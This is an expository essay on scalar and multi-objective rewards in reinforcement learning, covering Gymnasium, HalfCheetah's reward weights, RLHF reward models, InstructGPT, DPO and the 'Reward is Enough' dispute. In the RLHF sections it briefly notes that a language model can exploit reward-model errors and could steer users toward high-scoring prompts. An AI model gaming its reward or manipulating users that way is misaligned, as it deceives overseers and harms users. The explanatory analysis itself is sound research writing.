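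This uniformity saves work. Connecting 20 algorithms to 50 environments could take 1,000 separate pieces of code without a shared interface, but takes 70 with one, because each algorithm and each environment has to be adapted only once. Kwiatkowski and colleagues list five training libraries that work with Gymnasium, including Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, and a researcher who writes a new Gymnasium environment can use any of them immediately.

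A fixed reward also makes results comparable. Gym's developers promised to give an environment a new version number whenever they changed it, so that scores reported on the same version would measure the same thing. If every laboratory chose its own weights for several objectives, their totals couldn't be compared. This is a reason to agree on a format and on how to score results, but the format doesn't have to be a single number, since laboratories could also agree to publish a score for each objective.

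### HalfCheetah's hidden weights

HalfCheetah is a Gymnasium environment in which a flat, two-legged robot learns to run. At each step, the agent sets the torque on six joints, each between −1 and 1. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation gives the reward, which with the default weights is

reward = 1 × forward speed − 0.1 × squared effort

Squared effort is the sum of the squares of the six torques, so it lies between 0 and 6. Full torque on every joint lowers the reward by 0.6 points, which offsets the reward for 0.6 metres per second of speed. The table compares two hypothetical ways of running at the default weight and at half that weight.

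| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Squared effort | Reward per step at weight 0.1 | Reward per step at weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.0 | 4 | 5.60 | 5.80 |
| Gentle | 5.8 | 1 | 5.70 | 5.75 |

Over a 1,000-step episode, the gentle gait scores 100 points more than the fast one at the default weight of 0.1 and 50 fewer at 0.05. They tie at about 0.067. Researchers have also used the lower weight. The Chinese-language blog post *元强化学习算法* ("meta-reinforcement learning algorithms") reproduces code for a variant of HalfCheetah with a weight of 0.05.

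The ranking of two algorithms could therefore change even if neither algorithm did. Users can change the weight with one argument when they create the environment, but their scores are then not comparable with results at the default setting. They can also read both terms from `info`, but its entry names are less stable than the reward itself. Version 5 of HalfCheetah renamed `reward_run` to `reward_forward`, which breaks any program that looks up the old name.

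### Interfaces that allow other formats

DeepMind's own interface, *dm_env* (2019), includes a function, `reward_spec`, that specifies the format of an environment's rewards. The default is a single float, but the designer can replace it with an array or with nested dictionaries, lists or tuples of arrays. A taxi environment could return separate entries for minutes, energy and near-collisions. DeepMind's testing tools have accepted environments with such rewards since November 2019.

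TF-Agents, a training library built on Google's TensorFlow, also allows the reward to have a nested format, with one float as the default, according to TensorFlow's *tf_agents.trajectories.time_step_spec*. By contrast, MathWorks' toolbox for the MATLAB programming language requires a numeric scalar, according to its documentation, *Reinforcement Learning Environments*.

The dm_env interface is a limited exception to the single-float reward. It lets an environment send a vector but doesn't specify how the agent should use it. An algorithm such as Q-learning still has to rank actions to take its maximum, and code that expects a float will fail when it receives a dictionary. DeepMind also warns outside contributors that it is unlikely to accept changes to the interface, because so much of its research code depends on it. For the same reason, the reward would have been difficult to change later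 if the developers had fixed it as a float in 2019.

### What a user must change to pass a vector

Python doesn't check type annotations at runtime, so a user can rewrite `step` to return an array of two rewards and the environment will still work. But the array causes problems in the training program, where several parts are written to handle a single number.

| Part of the training program | With one float | With a vector |
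|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, which stores past steps for reuse | One number per step | One number per objective per step |
| Q-network | One output per action | One output per objective for each action, plus a rule for choosing between actions |
| Reward wrapper, which rescales or clips rewards | One scale | One scale per objective |
| Logger | One learning curve | One curve per objective |
| Saving the best policy so far | Keep the highest average return | A ranking of policies |

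A replay buffer normally stops with an error if a program tries to store two numbers in a slot meant for one. Other failures produce no error. For example, a logger that sums every entry in an array of rewards will add speed and effort with equal weights, and its learning curve will look normal.

The change to the network is small. An Atari agent with 18 actions and two objectives needs 36 outputs instead of 18. The rules for choosing between actions and for deciding which policy to save are harder, because both have to express somebody's preferences. A programmer who only wants to get the code running may add the objectives together in both places, which produces a scalar reward again, with weights that nobody chose deliberately.

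Wrappers, which are layers of code around an environment that alter what the agent receives, can also change the trade-offs. Many training programs use one to divide rewards by a measure of their typical variation. When the reward is a single float, this rescales the total but keeps the relative weights of its parts. But suppose the wrapper divides each of HalfCheetah's objectives by its own variation, say 2 for speed and 1 for squared effort. If the user then applies weights of 1 and 0.1, the effective weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so effort is penalized twice as heavily relative to speed as the user intended.

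### Several agents, one float each

In 2021, PettingZoo extended Gym's approach to environments with several agents, returning a dictionary with one float for each agent. Unity's machine-learning toolkit for games also gives each agent one float, and Waymo's driving simulator, Waymax, returns an array with one reward for each simulated object.

These arrays hold one reward per agent, whereas a vector reward holds one per objective. If four taxis each receive their own reward, each can maximise its own expected return without anyone deciding how one taxi's reward compares with another's. But each taxi's reward still has to combine minutes, energy and near-collisions into one number.

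In cooperative tasks, all the agents may share a single reward. The multi-agent version of Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* divides the robot's joints among several agents and gives each agent the ordinary HalfCheetah reward. Suppose each of six agents controls one joint, and the agent at the front foot goes from no torque to full torque without speeding up the robot. The reward falls by 0.1 for all six agents and does not identify which joint caused the drop.

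A shared reward suits a robot whose joints all work toward the same task. If taxis belong to competing companies, a shared reward would again require a common scale for the companies' gains and losses.

### Libraries that keep objectives separate

OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of robot-navigation tasks from 2019, separates safety from the reward. The reward measures progress on the task, and a second number, the cost, measures unsafe events such as entering a hazardous area. The cost is in the `info` dictionary, so `step` keeps its usual format and ordinary algorithms can run without using the cost. Algorithms for constrained MDPs use both numbers and are designed to keep the total cost below a set limit. Safety-Gymnasium, a later version by other researchers, returns the cost as a separate value alongside the reward.

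MO-Gymnasium replaces the float reward with an array. Its developers first released it in 2022 under another name, and it joined the Farama Foundation in January 2023. In the HalfCheetah example from Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2023), Gymnasium combines speed and effort with predefined weights, whereas MO-Gymnasium's environments leave the trade-off to the user. The rest of the interface is the same as Gymnasium's, so the benefits of a standard interface don't depend on the reward being a float.

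Researchers also needed algorithms that could learn from these arrays. In *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Alegre and colleagues wrote that the field lacked standard environments and ready-to-use algorithms, and that researchers had to rerun compute-heavy experiments for every comparison. Their toolkit combines MO-Gymnasium, which has more than 20 environments, with MORL-Baselines, a library of more than 10 algorithms. They published results for these algorithms so that others could compare new methods without repeating the training. In 2024, MOMAland extended the approach to several agents, each receiving its own reward vector.

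To run a standard algorithm on an MO-Gymnasium environment, a user can convert the reward array to a float with a wrapper called `LinearReward`. The user supplies the weights, and the wrapper returns the weighted sum at every step. In an example from the Farama Foundation, a simulated mining cart has three objectives with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The learner receives a single float, as it would in any other Gymnasium environment, but the weights are in the user's program, where readers can see and change them.

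`LinearReward` handles only weighted sums. A nonlinear rule, such as scoring the passenger's trip by the smaller of its two totals, needs a different wrapper that adds the running totals to the observation.

Even when the reward is a vector, the weights mean little without the units of its entries. According to the Farama Foundation's *mo-halfcheetah* documentation, weights of 1.0 and 0.1 recover Gymnasium's reward in version 5 of the environment, which changed the scale of the effort entry. In the earlier code shown by Felten and colleagues, that entry is Gymnasium's control cost, which already includes the factor of 0.1. The same weights would subtract only 0.01 points per unit of squared effort there, so the fast gait in the table above would score 5.96 and the gentle one 5.79, the reverse of their order in version 5.

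## 2017 to 2022: human comparisons are fitted with one reward model

HalfCheetah's designers could write its reward as a formula, but nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or answering a question helpfully. From 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind instead asked people to compare two outputs at a time. They trained a network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs that people chose, then used its score as the reward. Since the score is a single number, they could use existing learning algorithms unchanged.

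### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. While the agent practised, the program repeatedly showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell". The program refitted the reward model to these choices, and the agent learned from the updated scores.

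Most of the judges were contractors, who took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers judged two of the eight robot tasks. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots learned nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method also worked where no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour.

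Christiano and colleagues did not report how often judges agreed with each other, but they suggested that inconsistency between contractors might explain why human choices were often less useful in Atari than choices computed from the game score.

The researchers' instructions to the contractors settled some of the trade-offs. The cheetah robot had to move to the right as fast as possible. Gym's version of the task also penalizes effort, so its reward weighs speed against effort. The researchers removed the penalty, and with it that trade-off, because a judge can't see torque in a video.

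### From choices to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that links choices to scores in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two options, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) gives the second form, which depends only on the gap between the scores. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

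| Score gap, r(a) − r(b) | Predicted share choosing a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

To fit the scores, the program minimises a loss equal to −log P for each choice, where P is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. Suppose 73 of 100 judgements favour a over b. If g is the gap, the average loss is

L(g) = −0.73 log P(g) − 0.27 log(1 − P(g))

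The slope of this curve is P(g) − 0.73, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts 73%. The corresponding gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0.

The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one option, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 99 of 100 judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, while only 73 of 100 prefer careful medical advice to reckless advice. The gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6, for the spelling and ln(73/27), or about 1.0, for the advice. A language model trained on these scores gets more reward for correcting the spelling than for improving the advice, although no judge compared the two improvements.

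### InstructGPT

OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, a language model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs from about 33,000 prompts. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.
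3. The language model answered prompts and learned from the scores through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The reward also included a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first step, because the language model might otherwise exploit errors in the reward model.

Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer receives a single score. Its value therefore doesn't have to be a sum of values for its parts, unlike the value of a taxi trip.

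About 40 contractors supplied the training data for InstructGPT, after taking a test of how well they recognised harmful answers and handled sensitive subjects. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

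The contractors also had to trade off objectives. When a user asked for something harmful, the training instructions prioritized helpfulness, but the final evaluation instructions prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. A contractor who followed both could rank the same two answers in opposite orders. InstructGPT's trade-off between helpfulness and harm is implicit in thousands of rankings, so changing it may require new ones, whereas anyone can read and change the penalty for a near-collision in the taxi's reward.

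### What the formula presupposes

The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the identity of the judge, so it gives an answer the same score for everybody.

The scores also put all answers in one order, so they can't represent a cycle. A literal reading of the instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave for their one-legged robot can produce one. Contractors were to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right and, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. Suppose "roughly tied" means within 30 cm:

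| Clip | Distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 m | 0.8 m |
| B | 1.8 m | 1.0 m |
| C | 1.6 m | 1.2 m |

Judges prefer B to A and C to B on height, but A to C on distance. If they always choose this way and compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The model then predicts a 50% chance for each choice, even though the judges always make the same choice for a given pair.

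Even without cycles, the formula restricts the pattern of choices. If 73% of judges prefer a to b and 73% prefer b to c, the two reward gaps add up to 2.0, so under the formula 88% must prefer a to c, though real judges may not follow this rule.

The formula also treats disagreement as noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that each answer has a fixed quality and that each comparison is affected by random noise with a bell-shaped logistic distribution. On this reading, a person who chooses the lower-scoring answer has departed at random from a shared standard. Christiano and colleagues added a second source of noise by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time, so a 73 to 27 split gives a gap of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

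The same 73–27 split could come from two different groups of judges. In one, every judge picks the first answer 73% of the time. In the other, 73% of judges always pick the first answer and the rest always pick the second.

| | Every judge wavers | Every judge has a firm view |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for the first answer | 73% | 73% |
| Fitted score gap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two different judges agree | 61% | 61% |
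| The same judge, asked twice, gives the same answer | 61% | 100% |

Always giving the first answer suits each judge better than always giving the second if the judges waver, but if their views are firm, it gives 27% of them an answer they always reject. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, and research since 2023 has examined how this affects people in a minority.

To save money, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by just one contractor each, so the data can't show whether people held firm but different views on a given comparison or were wavering. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that several labels per example could reveal where contractors disagreed. But as the table shows, labels from different people aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. Researchers would also have to ask the same person again or track each person's answers to related questions.

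Different divisions of opinion can produce the same 73% agreement rate. Two contractors would agree about that often if every pair of answers split the group 84 to 16, not 73 to 27, or if everyone had the same view on 45% of pairs and the group split evenly on the rest.

Finally, the formula can't represent a judge who is unable to compare two options. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip but discarded every "can't tell" answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an answer can be informative, because it may mean that one option is safer and the other faster. The paper proposes a model with several scores that keeps these answers. In the 2017 experiments, however, contractors were also told to choose "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip, so the answer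 didn't always indicate a conflict between objectives.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same aim as InstructGPT's last step: a high score without too much change from a reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy that best meets this aim is

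π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to the answers. DPO uses ordinary supervised learning to adjust the policy until these probabilities fit the human choices.

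*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that DPO eliminates "the need for explicit reward modeling". DPO still has an implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is a single number for each answer and replaces r in the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO therefore still gives each answer one score for all judges, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences and treats disagreement between judges as noise.

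With the same 73 to 27 split and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the two answers in the ratio 73 to 27 if β is 1. If β is 0.1, the ratio is exp(0.995/0.1), or about 21,000 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5. A designer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the comparisons also makes the minority's preferred answer much rarer. The optimal policy for a separate reward model follows the same equation, so lowering β has the same effect on it.

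### Scores for different prompts

A reward model also leaves open how answers to one prompt compare with answers to another. Suppose it gives two answers to a medical question scores of 1 and 2, and gives two poems written for another prompt scores of 8 and 9. Subtracting 7 from both poems' scores leaves the gap between them at 1. If people only compared answers to the same prompt, the new scores fit their choices just as well as the old ones, so the data can't show whether the better poem is a better response than the better medical answer.

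Adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the scores of all its answers doesn't change the predicted preferences between them. Rafailov and colleagues call rewards that differ only by such an amount equivalent. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers doesn't change either, so this common test can't detect the difference.

The robot clips were less ambiguous in this respect because they usually started from different states, so people were comparing different situations within a task. But Christiano and colleagues warned that this made the choices harder to interpret.

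The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, but the network still has to output some number. *InfAlign* (2024) tested a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness by scoring 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. Answers to different prompts could get the same score but rank differently among the answers to their own prompt.

During training, subtracting a baseline can remove the arbitrary amount. If the baseline is the average score for each prompt, the medical answers have advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, and so do the poems. If the baseline is 5 for every prompt, the medical answers have advantages of −4 and −3, and the poems +3 and +4. A learner that happens to try only the better medical answer will then make it less probable. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the contractors' example answers averaged 0, but this doesn't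 remove differences between prompts.

Such errors cancel on average. If the learner tries both medical answers equally often, it penalizes the worse one more, so the better one becomes more probable. The arbitrary amounts therefore add noise but don't change which policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this noise can make training unstable.

PPO normally reduces it by learning to predict the score for each prompt, so the reduction depends on how accurate the predictions are. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) instead adjusts each score using the scores of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. According to *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), two equivalent rewards can produce different updates in PPO but always produce the same one in DPO.

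Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and usually dividing by the standard deviation. *VeriGate* (2026) proves for a variant of GRPO that the advantages stay the same if a constant is added to all of a prompt's rewards or if they are all multiplied by the same positive number. The division also removes the size of the gap between scores, so two answers get advantages of −1 and +1 whether their scores differ by 0.1 or by 8.

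A baseline doesn't help when a program uses the raw scores to compare answers to different prompts. For example, if it keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all answers as training data, it may keep every poem and no medical answer. A fixed safety threshold has the same weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends converting the scores into calibrated probabilities for such uses. The problem can also arise in long conversations, where an answer influences the user's next prompt. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the language model can increase it by steering the user towards prompts that happen to have high scores. InstructGPT avoided this because each episode ended after one answer.

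Comparing scores across prompts requires more information. One option is to train on absolute ratings, which *Poolwise* shows would tie each prompt's average score to its average rating. Using ratings this way assumes that raters apply the scale the same way to every prompt. Another option is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid this. But people must then decide, for example, whether a poem fulfils its request better than a medical answer fulfils a different request, and they may have no common standard for that.

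### Assumptions from older fields

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF's assumptions to economics, psychology and control theory. It distinguishes assumptions, which researchers state openly, from presumptions, which are part of their usual practice.

The assumption that every preference can be measured came from economics and philosophy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only one person's preferences, but RLHF uses a single score to represent the preferences of many people. Lambert and colleagues list as a presumption the idea that one model can do this by aggregating people's utilities, and note that economists disagree about whether such aggregation is possible.

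The word "reward" came from psychologists' experiments on animal learning, where it measures how good an action is. The assumption in RLHF that a higher score means better behaviour comes from this tradition. A reward model's score is an estimate fitted to comparisons, so a language model can raise it without improving its answers.

The methods for maximising a total came from control theory, where engineers developed them for tasks with a clear measure of success, such as using as little energy as possible. These methods also rely on the assumption that the same action in the same state earns the same reward. But people's preferences change over time and with context, and may even change during a long labelling session. Lambert and colleagues say that modelling these preferences is at best "compressing a multi-reward environment to a single function representation".

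They discuss the history and logic of the method but do not measure how much harm these assumptions cause. They ask whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as information, and why a judgement about healthcare should count as much in training as one about food.

### Why engineers used one reward model

A single score let researchers reuse existing algorithms and software. Christiano and colleagues noted that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the reward model's output. Their robot and game tasks ran in Gym, whose interface already used one floating-point reward per step.

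Comparisons were also easier to collect than ratings. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25. Having a person score every step was impractical because the agents needed thousands of hours of experience.

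Pooling everyone's choices let one reward model learn from all of the limited data. If InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had been divided equally among 40 contractors, each contractor's reward model would have had about 825 to learn from. Each model would also have needed its own training run. Ouyang and colleagues were already saving computing power by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, although their largest language model had 175 billion.

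Ouyang and colleagues also used the single score to choose which version of the imitation-trained model to keep, and to pick the winner when two researchers competed to write the best introductory prompt for GPT-3.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) gave some evidence that one reward model could serve more people than those who trained it. OpenAI researchers divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the fifth. The small drop suggests that the contractors shared many preferences. But they had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

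Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that these were the right people to represent everyone else. They wrote that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested training models that could adapt to different groups' preferences. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and a model adapted to one group could affect people outside it.

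## From 2021: the dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

Sutton's reward hypothesis is a claim about goals. In 2021, *Reward is Enough*, which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, went further and argued that maximising reward could explain intelligence in animals and produce it in machines. Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors replied that a scalar reward is not enough for either purpose, in a preprint that year and a journal article in 2022.

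### What *Reward is Enough* claims

Silver and colleagues propose that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve a single end, "the maximisation of reward". They imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. None of these abilities needs its own reward. Lecture slides on the paper, McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, contrast this with the traditional approach in artificial intelligence, which gives each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception.

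Some critics thought the thesis explained too little. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it almost meaninglessly vague and objected that Silver and colleagues repeatedly asserted it instead of offering specific evidence. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper replaced "reward" with "physics" throughout and found that the same arguments supported the thesis that physics is enough.

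Sutton's own account partly explains why the thesis is hard to test. In his interview with AIhub, he followed McCarthy in defining intelligence in terms of the ability to achieve goals. He said that if reward expresses the goal, an agent with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Experiments cannot refute a definition, but we can still ask whether one number can express every goal.

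Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar observation, meaning a single number, and write that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution to special cases, and prefer a general method that would cover those cases too. Sutton had been blunter in 2015, when he told the speakers after a talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report this in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post about the reply to Silver and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

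In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even a basic form of language. They doubt that it could account for how people use language to persuade someone while keeping that person's trust, because the speaker is then pursuing two aims that can conflict.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

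Their first technical argument is that a weighted sum can make some good compromises impossible to find. Suppose a taxi can take three roads. The motorway scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for comfort, the lake road scores 0 and 10, and the back road scores 4 and 4. All three are Pareto-optimal. With weights of w for punctuality and 1 − w for comfort, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights give the back road the highest total. A passenger who wants at least 3 points of each on every trip would still choose the back road.

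The example depends on judging each trip separately. A taxi that alternates between the motorway and the lake road averages 5 points on each objective, which beats the back road on both. If only the averages matter and the taxi may alternate, using a weighted sum excludes nothing useful.

For the passenger who judges each trip, the obvious answer is a nonlinear scalar reward that gives the taxi its punctuality score if comfort reaches 3 and a large penalty otherwise. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible but point out drawbacks. Comfort may reach the threshold and later fall below it, so the program can calculate the true score only at the end of the trip, and an agent that receives no reward until then learns slowly. The agent also needs the running totals as part of its state, and Vamplew and colleagues ask why it should not learn directly from those totals.

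A program can partly avoid the delay by calculating a provisional score after every step and giving the agent the change in score as a reward. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score, but running totals are still necessary. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that slow learning does not contradict *Reward is Enough*, which makes no claim about how quickly an agent learns.

A scalar score for each trip is not enough when the designer wants to apply a nonlinear rule to the average punctuality and comfort of many trips. An agent that receives only the scores can maximise their average, but it cannot work out average punctuality or average comfort from them. If it learns from the vector of punctuality and comfort instead, it can pursue either aim.

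A scalar reward also cannot represent dictionary orderings like those Hausner studied. A very large penalty for crashes approximates a strict priority for safety, but with any finite penalty, a large enough time saving outweighs a small enough increase in crash risk.

Both sides claim to have the more general method. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so an agent built for vectors can handle scalars, but not the reverse. A defender of scalar reward can answer that once somebody has fixed the rule for combining the entries of each episode's reward vector, the agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. This answer works for one agent with a settled rule, but less well for several agents. A standard game with one payoff per player always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player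 gains by changing strategy alone. A game with vector payoffs may have none, even if everyone knows how each player combines the entries.

### An agent still has to rank its options

An agent with a vector reward still has to choose between plans. A separate forum post from 2021, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, gives two reasons why learners use scalars. To pick the better of two plans, an agent has to compare them on one scale. It also has to learn which plans to consider at all, and the probability of considering a plan is a single number. A commenter noted that, in principle, plans can be ordered without giving them numbers. The post's author agreed but could not think of a practical scheme that was fundamentally different from using scalars.

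Vamplew and colleagues do not dispute this. In the method they recommend, the agent receives a reward vector and a utility function, and combines the entries itself. The dispute is therefore partly about where the entries are combined. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they are combined before the agent receives the reward, and the agent can't recover the separate entries.

Where the components of a reward are added up matters even if behaviour stays the same. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* proposes that an agent learn a separate value for each component and add the values up whenever it compares plans. With a plain sum, the agent would make the same choices as a scalar agent, but a person could look up which component made a plan attractive. If an AI system rated a plan highly, for example, its developers could see whether it expected the plan to fulfil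 yesterday's command or last week's.

Gym's `info` dictionary already lets a designer record the parts of past rewards. Separate values would also show what the agent expects each part to be in future. The post's author, who called the idea brainstorming, guessed that using 20 values instead of one would increase computation by a few per cent. Learning a separate policy for each component would multiply computation several times.

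### Changing priorities after training

Vamplew and colleagues give more weight to what happens when people change their minds. They cite rapid shifts in public attitudes to climate change, animal rights and public health. An agent trained on one scalar has learned only about that scalar, so when the reward changes, it has to gather new experience and meanwhile acts on outdated priorities.

This can be slow with temporal-difference learning. Suppose a company stops paying a taxi a bonus at the end of a 20-step trip. Even if each update completely replaces the old estimate, the first trip corrects only the estimate for the last step. The second trip corrects the step before, and the correction takes 20 trips to reach the start. If the taxi had a separate value estimate for the bonus, the company could set that estimate's weight to zero, and the taxi would ignore the bonus from its next decision.

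That immediate change can be wrong, because the separate values describe what happens under the old policy. Suppose the left-hand road leads to a junction where the taxi has always taken a fast, bumpy turn instead of a slow, smooth one, so its comfort value for that road is low. If the passenger now wants only comfort, the taxi will avoid the road, even though it could take the smooth turn. Vamplew and colleagues instead recommend learning good policies for many possible utility functions in advance, which avoids this error but takes more computing.

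One answer from defenders of scalar reward is that an agent with a model of its environment can simulate the consequences of its actions and re-plan as soon as the reward changes. A commenter on *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* noted that psychologists test whether a mouse plans with a model by changing the reward at the end of a maze. A mouse that does so switches quickly, while one that doesn't has to reach the end several times first. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent with a model would still need many observations of the new reward. This is true if the agent has to discover the reward by experience, but if the designers can give it the new reward formula, it needs only time to plan.

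The other answer is to put the weights into the state, as Rowe and colleagues did with their simulated cars, while each car still maximised a scalar. This meets the objection for any change of weights within the range used in training. The designers still had to measure each objective separately to apply different weights, so the simulator contained a reward vector even though the agent received only the weighted sum.

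Neither approach prepares an agent for an objective that nobody measured. Vamplew and colleagues propose that people repeatedly review and adjust an agent's behaviour. If people's preferences change, they may only need to choose another policy that the agent has already learned, but a new objective may require them to change the system itself.

### Evidence from animals and brains

Vamplew and colleagues argue that evolution has produced vector rewards, as might be expected if they are useful. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, safety, sex and company, usually without representing reproduction as a goal. Even salt has several signals, which come from taste receptors, sensations of swallowing and digestion, and detectors of the concentration of the blood.

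The same facts can also support Silver and colleagues' position. Evolution, with one measure of success, produced creatures with many drives, so a machine that maximises one reward might also develop many internal objectives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they answer that the machine would have to modify its own structure, and that designers who already know the objectives would do better to build them in.

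In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as a temporal-difference error broadcast widely as one signal. An animal that receives exactly the food it expected has an error of zero and releases no extra dopamine, however good the food is. Vamplew and colleagues therefore distinguish dopamine from reward itself. On this view, a single dopamine signal would not show that the brain's reward is a scalar. They add that even a single reward signal in the brain would not prove Silver and colleagues right, because it would have evolved to serve several objectives. This second argument is weaker, because a signal that combines several objectives is what Silver and colleagues mean by a scalar reward.

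Their better argument is that the relative value of different things depends on context. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent these values in a common currency, but the value it represents for food is higher when an animal is hungry, and for drink when it is thirsty.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) are also critics of scalar reward, but in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* they show why changing exchange rates between needs are not enough to refute it. A fixed "drive function" can turn several needs into one number, and the state can include whatever changes their importance. For example, the drive could be the sum of the squares of an animal's food and water shortages, and the reward could be the amount by which an action reduces the drive.

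| Shortage of food and water | Drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The same function makes food worth five times as much as water in the first row and a fifth as much in the second. This answers the argument from context, provided the agent can observe both shortages.

Hamidi and Deacon think the real difficulty is that bodies have lethal limits. An animal may need to keep a risk within some limit and gain nothing from reducing it further. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, hiding brings neither, and the animal's limit is an average risk of 1%. Its best policy is to forage half the time. But if its scalar reward is 1 per unit of food minus a penalty for death, it should always forage when the penalty is below 500 and always hide when it is above 500. At exactly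 500, every mixture earns the same reward, so the animal has no reason to prefer foraging half the time.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to animals only if they treat risk as a limit. A scalar maximiser also avoids death, because a dead animal earns no more rewards. The two accounts differ over whether an animal would exceed its risk limit for a large enough meal, and Hamidi and Deacon offer no measurements of this.

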